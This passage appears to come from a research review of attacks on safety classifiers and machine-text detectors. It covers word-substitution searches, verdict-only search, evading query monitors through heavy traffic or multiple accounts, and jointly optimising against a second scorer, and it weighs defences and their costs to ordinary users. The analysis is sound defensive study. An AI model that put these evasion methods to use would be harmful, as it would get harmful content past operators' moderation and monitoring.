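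*Q-FAKER* (2025) suggests that a text can change a good deal and still look toxic to people. Four people labelled texts as sensitive or toxic, and on one dataset their accuracy was 84% for originals and 82% for altered versions. Q-FAKER generates new text without querying the target, so these results don't show how well a token search would do.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Attacks on detectors of machine-written text have the same objective as attacks on safety scores. Shi and colleagues let their attack replace up to 20% of the words in a text, not counting very common words and proper names. That came to about seven tokens per text. The attack used 70 queries per text and an evolutionary search instead of coordinate ascent.

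One detector, built on RoBERTa (a later version of BERT), identifies text from GPT-2, an early language model. The search succeeded on 68% of the texts that the detector had originally caught. Random substitutions from the same kind of candidate list succeeded on only 2%, and paraphrasing on 4%, so nearly all of the search's success here depended on access to the score.

Against OpenAI's detector for ChatGPT text, random substitutions worked almost as well as the guided search. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector caught 30% of news texts and 54% of long answers before any attack. Random substitutions reduced both figures to 2%, and the guided search reduced them to zero. Because the detector missed so many texts even without an attack, these low rates are weaker evidence about the search than the 68% figure.

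*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) reports a very different result from a greedy attack, also on a RoBERTa detector. BERT proposed replacements, and at each step the search kept the one that lowered the score most. On 49 of 50 texts, no replacement lowered the score enough to be worth making. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the signal is spread across the whole text instead of depending on a few words.

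That may be right, but a very high starting score could produce the same result. Machine-written texts scored 0.999 on average. Creanga and Dinu don't define "worth making", but if the search required the score to fall by at least 0.01, a single replacement would have to lower the logit by 2.4 from that starting point. This is more than six times the average gain per replacement estimated for Thapliyal's attack. Repeating the test with logits would show whether the replacements had no effect or one too small to see in the probability.

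The resistant detector also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts at a threshold of 0.5. If most formal writing scores above the threshold, replacing one formal word with another is unlikely to bring a text below it. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine-written texts.

Shi and colleagues' search may have done better because it starts with several words already replaced and then combines the best versions. When no single replacement helps, greedy search stops at the first step, but this search can still find combinations that do. The two studies also used different detectors, training data and sources of candidates, so we can't tell how much the search itself contributed. *RAFT* (2024) also reported that word substitution can defeat detectors of machine-written text, contrary to Creanga and Dinu's result.

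### What carries over to safety scores

The search should interact with LLM safety scores in the same way, and have the same trouble with scores close to 1 and with changes that help only in combination. The difference between 68% and 2% in Shi and colleagues' experiment also suggests that hiding the score could stop some attacks, but the results for OpenAI's detector show that hiding it won't protect a detector that random changes already defeat.

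The success rates don't carry over to safety scores, because a machine-written text is still machine-written after its meaning changes. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, substitution changed "breast cancer" to "bone cancer" in a news story. This made the story wrong, but a machine-text detector that passed it would still have made a mistake. Shi and colleagues asked people to rate only whether altered texts were fluent and plausible, which is reasonable when the attacker wants to pass off machine text as human. Those ratings would not be enough for a safety score, since substitution can leave a prompt fluent and plausible but harmless.

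The two kinds of detector should also respond to different changes. Style shows in word choice throughout a text, so a machine-text detector can still recognise it after a few substitutions. A safety scorer should depend mainly on the content of the request, so synonyms should barely change its score, while replacing the key verb or noun should change it a lot. If synonyms alone lower the score substantially, the scorer is probably responding more to particular words than to the request. Running the same search once with strict synonyms and once with any replacement would help tell these cases apart.

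## Deployed detectors: what the attacker sees and what the operator can change

Perspective, a public service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives comments a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Shortly after its launch in 2017, it seemed to respond to particular words more than to meaning. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration website and changed how the abusive words were written. The scores fell from between 0.79 and 0.91 to between 0.02 and 0.20, an average fall of 0.72, so all nine phrases would have crossed any threshold from 0.21 to 0.79. When the researchers instead negated the phrases, which removed the insult, the scores stayed between 0.65 and 0.84.

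A reader could still recognise each altered insult, so the doubts about lost meaning hardly apply here. But the team picked the changes by hand instead of running a token substitution search, and varied them for demonstration. The nine results show how far a score could fall, but the team did not report how many attempts failed, so we can't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

Older results on Perspective are also weak evidence about the service today. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and report that Jigsaw retrained the model without fixed versions or a changelog. When researchers rescored one benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. This cut the number of toxic labels by 49%, so an operator who kept the same threshold would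 have lost about half of those flags without any attack. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language after a further update in 2022.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts, but a substitution attack needs scores for new variants, so nobody will be able to test one there after that date.

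### Who gets a score and who gets a verdict

Other moderation services differ in how much they reveal. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. An example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, gives a violence score of 0.8599265510337075, so rounding hides almost nothing from whoever reads the response.

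In the 2023 version of its interface, *Content Safety Service*, Microsoft's text analysis service returns a severity on either four levels (0, 2, 4 and 6) or eight (0 to 7). Suppose an operator blocks everything at level 4 or above and a text starts at level 6. With eight levels, an attacker can see the text reach 5 and then 4 before it passes, but with four levels, only the 4 is visible. A replacement that doesn't change the level looks useless, as it does with a rounded score.

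A separate Microsoft service called Prompt Shields, which looks for attacks in prompts and documents, returns only true or false.

The service returns all these outputs to the operator who calls it. A website can receive a score of 0.86 and tell its user only that the message was blocked. But if anyone can open an account with the same service, an attacker who knows which service the website uses can get the scores directly, although the website's threshold may remain secret.

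Some products give users feedback on purpose. Discourse, a forum platform, has a Perspective plugin that can warn people before they post if their draft scores above a set threshold. The warning may lead someone to reconsider an angry comment, but it also lets an attacker check whether each draft crosses the threshold without posting it.

Operators have good reason to want the score, because they can't adjust the threshold to suit their forum if they receive only a verdict. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic, which no real forum resembles. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity on that dataset, it would mean only about an 11% chance on a forum where one comment in 20 is toxic. Operators who set their own threshold have to keep checking it, since OpenAI warns that policies built on its category scores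 may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

### Searching with only a verdict

Hiding the score doesn't change R, the largest reduction available to the attacker, so every threshold crossing that was possible before is still possible. But the attacker can no longer use the score to guide the search.

How much that matters depends on how many altered versions pass. In the lantern example, the score-based search crossed the threshold after 15 queries. With verdicts alone, each single replacement returns "flagged", so the first round provides no information to guide the same search. But 13 of the 81 possible versions score below 0.5, and an attacker trying versions at random would find one after about six queries on average.

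One of the 13 is "mauve lamp near the stream", which changes all four replaceable words. The attacker can then restore the original words one at a time and keep each restoration that still passes. After four more queries, the attacker has restored "river" and "beside" but not "purple" or "lantern", which leaves the same two replacements that the score-based search found. TextHacker, the verdict-only attack mentioned earlier, works similarly.

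That text is short and has many candidate substitutions. If only one altered version in a million passes, an attacker trying random changes needs about a million queries, while one who can search using the scores may need only a few hundred. Attacks on detectors of machine-written text suggest that hiding the score helps most when random changes rarely get past the detector.

An attacker can also search on a different model whose scores are visible and submit only the finished text to the deployed detector. This failed when Leong searched on DeBERTa and tried the results on Llama Guard, but it may work between more similar models. Verdict-only access increases the work an attack takes, sometimes by a very large factor, but doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail.

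### Limiting and watching queries

If an operator allows each user 50 checks a day, a search that ranks the positions again in every round would take about a week to make ten replacements in a 20-token text, because it needs about 350 queries. Trying every possible replacement in each round would take 60 days. The suffix attack on DeBERTa, at an estimated 64,000 scored texts per prompt, would take three and a half years. But the evolutionary search on machine-text detectors used only 70 queries per text, so it would finish on the second day.

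Limits on the services themselves are much looser because their customers are businesses with many users. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, an undated documentation page that may no longer be current, gives a limit of 1,000 requests per 10 seconds, which allows 350 queries in 3.5 seconds. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and Jigsaw raised quotas on request. A useful limit has to apply to each end user, and usually only the operator of the website or chatbot can tell those users apart.

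Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking a user after several failed attempts to pass the threshold, but they did not test this. Blocking is well suited to stopping the basic search, because most of the queries it makes before crossing the threshold are flagged. It is less suited to stopping a verdict-only attack, which starts from a version that passes and may be flagged less often. They also noticed that a change that lowered the score of one phrase was likely to work in others, so an attacker who has learned what works may need very few queries.

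Near-identical queries are another sign of a search. In a one-token-at-a-time search on a 20-token text, each query shares at least 19 tokens with the text it modifies. A monitor that compares each message with the user's recent ones could detect this long chain of small edits, but people revising a draft produce the same pattern. In 2017, Perspective was fast enough for publishers to show commenters a toxicity rating while they typed, and such a feature sends a series of nearly identical texts for each comment. The number of edits would distinguish most writers from a 350-query search, but not from one that needs ten queries.

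Leong measured a different kind of monitor, which uses the scores of all incoming texts but not their wording. It compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. In 800 test runs, the input switched at a known point from harmless prompts to mostly harmful or attacked ones. The monitor detected the change without a false alarm in 86.8% of runs, and detection with the 100-score window took about 40 texts on average.

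Attacks that have already succeeded are much harder for such a monitor to notice. Leong fed it 22 texts that had evaded DeBERTa, repeated in different orders. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores raised an alarm in 2 of 40 runs, because those texts score like harmless ones. A monitor on Llama Guard's scores for the same texts raised an alarm in 14 of 40.

Heavy traffic can also hide an attack. In one simulation, the monitor detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of the traffic was harmful. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time did so at 4%, after about 900 texts. A search of 350 queries among 100,000 other messages is 0.35% of the traffic, so a monitor on the combined stream would probably miss it, even though those queries would make up most of a single account's record.

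False alarms also depend heavily on the traffic. When Leong replaced uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

An attacker can try to evade any query monitoring by varying the queries or spreading them over several accounts. Varying them makes the attack harder, because when more than one thing changes between two queries, the attacker can't tell which change moved the score. For the operator, a monitor loose enough to link varied queries will also link more unrelated ones, and linking accounts means keeping more data about all users.

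### A second scorer as an alarm

An attack fitted to one scorer may not change another scorer's score. Leong used this to build an alarm that goes off when a second scorer disagrees strongly with the first, and tested it on the 49 texts that DeBERTa scored as safe after the suffix attack.

With Llama Guard as the second scorer, the alarm caught 37 of the 49 (75.5%, 95% interval 62% to 85%). Random suffixes of the same length triggered it only 12.2% of the time, so gibberish alone does not explain the detections. The best single partner was Text-Moderation, which caught 46 of the 49 despite having the same architecture as DeBERTa. In this small comparison, the second scorer helped because the attacker had not optimised against it, and choosing a different kind of model had no clear benefit.

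General-purpose models also worked as second scorers, though Leong used a simpler rule for them. The rule flagged a text if the model rated it at 0.5 or more and DeBERTa rated it below 0.5. GPT-4o-mini caught 41 of the 49 attacked texts. It also rated 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts at 0.5 or more, a false positive rate of 0.7%. GPT-5.1 caught 46 and wrongly flagged 6 of 1,000.

These models' scores depended mostly on the request and little on the suffix. Across 20 models and 49 prompts, adding the suffix moved the score from above 0.5 to below it in 59 of 980 cases (6%). No prompt evaded more than eight of the models.

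The attacks in this test left the original request intact. If a token substitution attack makes the request harmless, a second scorer should give it a low score. A second scorer would therefore also be a rough check on whether the request kept its meaning, although a low score could mean either that the text is harmless or that the attack worked on both models.

### How false alarms add up

If any of several scorers can raise the alarm, each one adds its own mistakes. Write φᵢ for the false positive rate of scorer i. If the mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

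1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₖ).

The models' mistakes are rarely independent, because an odd but harmless text can confuse several models at once. However dependent the mistakes are, the rate at which at least one model makes a mistake lies between the largest single rate and the sum of all the rates.

For the disagreement alarm, Leong set each threshold at the 95th percentile of disagreement on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs set it off. If the scorers' false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be 9.75% with two scorers and 14.3% with three. But adding Llama Guard to Text-Moderation raised detection only from 46 to 48 of the 49 texts, and adding ShieldGemma, another guard model, raised it no further.

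On a million harmless messages that behave like the clean inputs, one such scorer would raise about 50,000 false alarms and two up to 100,000. To keep the total at 5%, the operator could allow each scorer only 2.5%, which would require stricter thresholds and perhaps yield fewer than 48 detections. Leong did not make this adjustment. For gpt-4o-mini and GPT-5.1 together, the same formula gives about 1.3%, a much more manageable rate.

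Requiring both second scorers to agree before the alarm goes off would reduce false alarms instead, but an attacker who has beaten the first scorer would need to fool only one of the other two.

### When the attacker optimises against both scorers

The alarm depends on the two scores disagreeing, so an attacker who can lower both avoids it. The joint attack on two DeBERTa checkpoints described earlier succeeded on 6 of 13 prompts, while an attack on only one checkpoint brought both scores below 0.5 for 1 of 6. The samples are too small to measure the difference, but one would expect the joint attack to succeed more often.

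Leong also tested an attacker who tries to lower the first score while keeping the disagreement small. If f is the first score and g the second, this attacker minimises

f + λ(g − f)²,

where λ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Suppose that the second score stays at 1 whatever the attacker does. The expression is then lowest at f = 1 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 2, that is 0.75, so the attacker's own penalty for disagreement stops the first score well above the threshold.

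This happened fairly often on one pair of models, where 14 of 20 prompts ended with the first score still at 0.5 or above, nine of them between 0.745 and 0.758. On a second pair, only 3 of 10 prompts were blocked. The calculation also applies only to this objective and to a second score that doesn't move, so it is not a general barrier.

All these attackers had the weights of both models. A black-box attacker would need some signal from each, which gives the operator a reason to keep the second scorer private. If an alarm visibly blocks the message, the attacker learns the two models' combined verdict. If it quietly sends the message to a reviewer, the attacker learns nothing immediately, but the message may be answered before the reviewer reads it.

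### What ordinary users pay

| Measure | Effect on the attacker | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the score from end users | Removes the direction of the search, unless the score is available elsewhere | Small, apart from less helpful warnings |
| Hide the score from operators too | Also closes the route through an operator account | Operators can't fit the threshold to their traffic, and researchers can't study the scores |
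| Limit checks per user | Stops long searches but not short ones | Delays for people who write or revise a lot |
| Watch for near-identical queries | Exposes simple searches | Suspicion of people editing drafts, and storage of their messages |
| Add a second scorer | Catches many attacks fitted to the first | More false alarms, some delay and a small charge |

Hiding the score from end users is the least disruptive of these changes, and many operators can do it without changing the detector. Hiding it from operators as well does much more harm, because they need it to correct a badly placed threshold. Lowering the threshold instead flags many legitimate questions, and the tightened calibration target described earlier can lead the detector to block everything.

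A second scorer is inexpensive. In Leong's tests, gpt-4o-mini cost about $0.033 per 1,000 calls, or $33 for a million messages, and its median response time was 0.67 seconds. If the operator runs both scorers at once, the user waits only for the slower one.

The false alarms are a bigger burden. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a million harmless messages would set off 7,000 alarms. If the same traffic contained 100 attacked texts that had beaten the first scorer, and the alarm caught 84 of them, only about 1.2% of all alarms would be real. Blocking every flagged message would turn away the 7,000 harmless ones, and reviewing those for a minute each would take about 117 hours.

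An operator could reduce false alarms by sending the second scorer only messages from accounts with suspicious query patterns. If those accounts sent 1% of the harmless messages and the false positive rate stayed the same, false alarms would fall from 7,000 to 70. But if an attacker did the searching on another model and submitted only one finished text, that text would never reach the second scorer.
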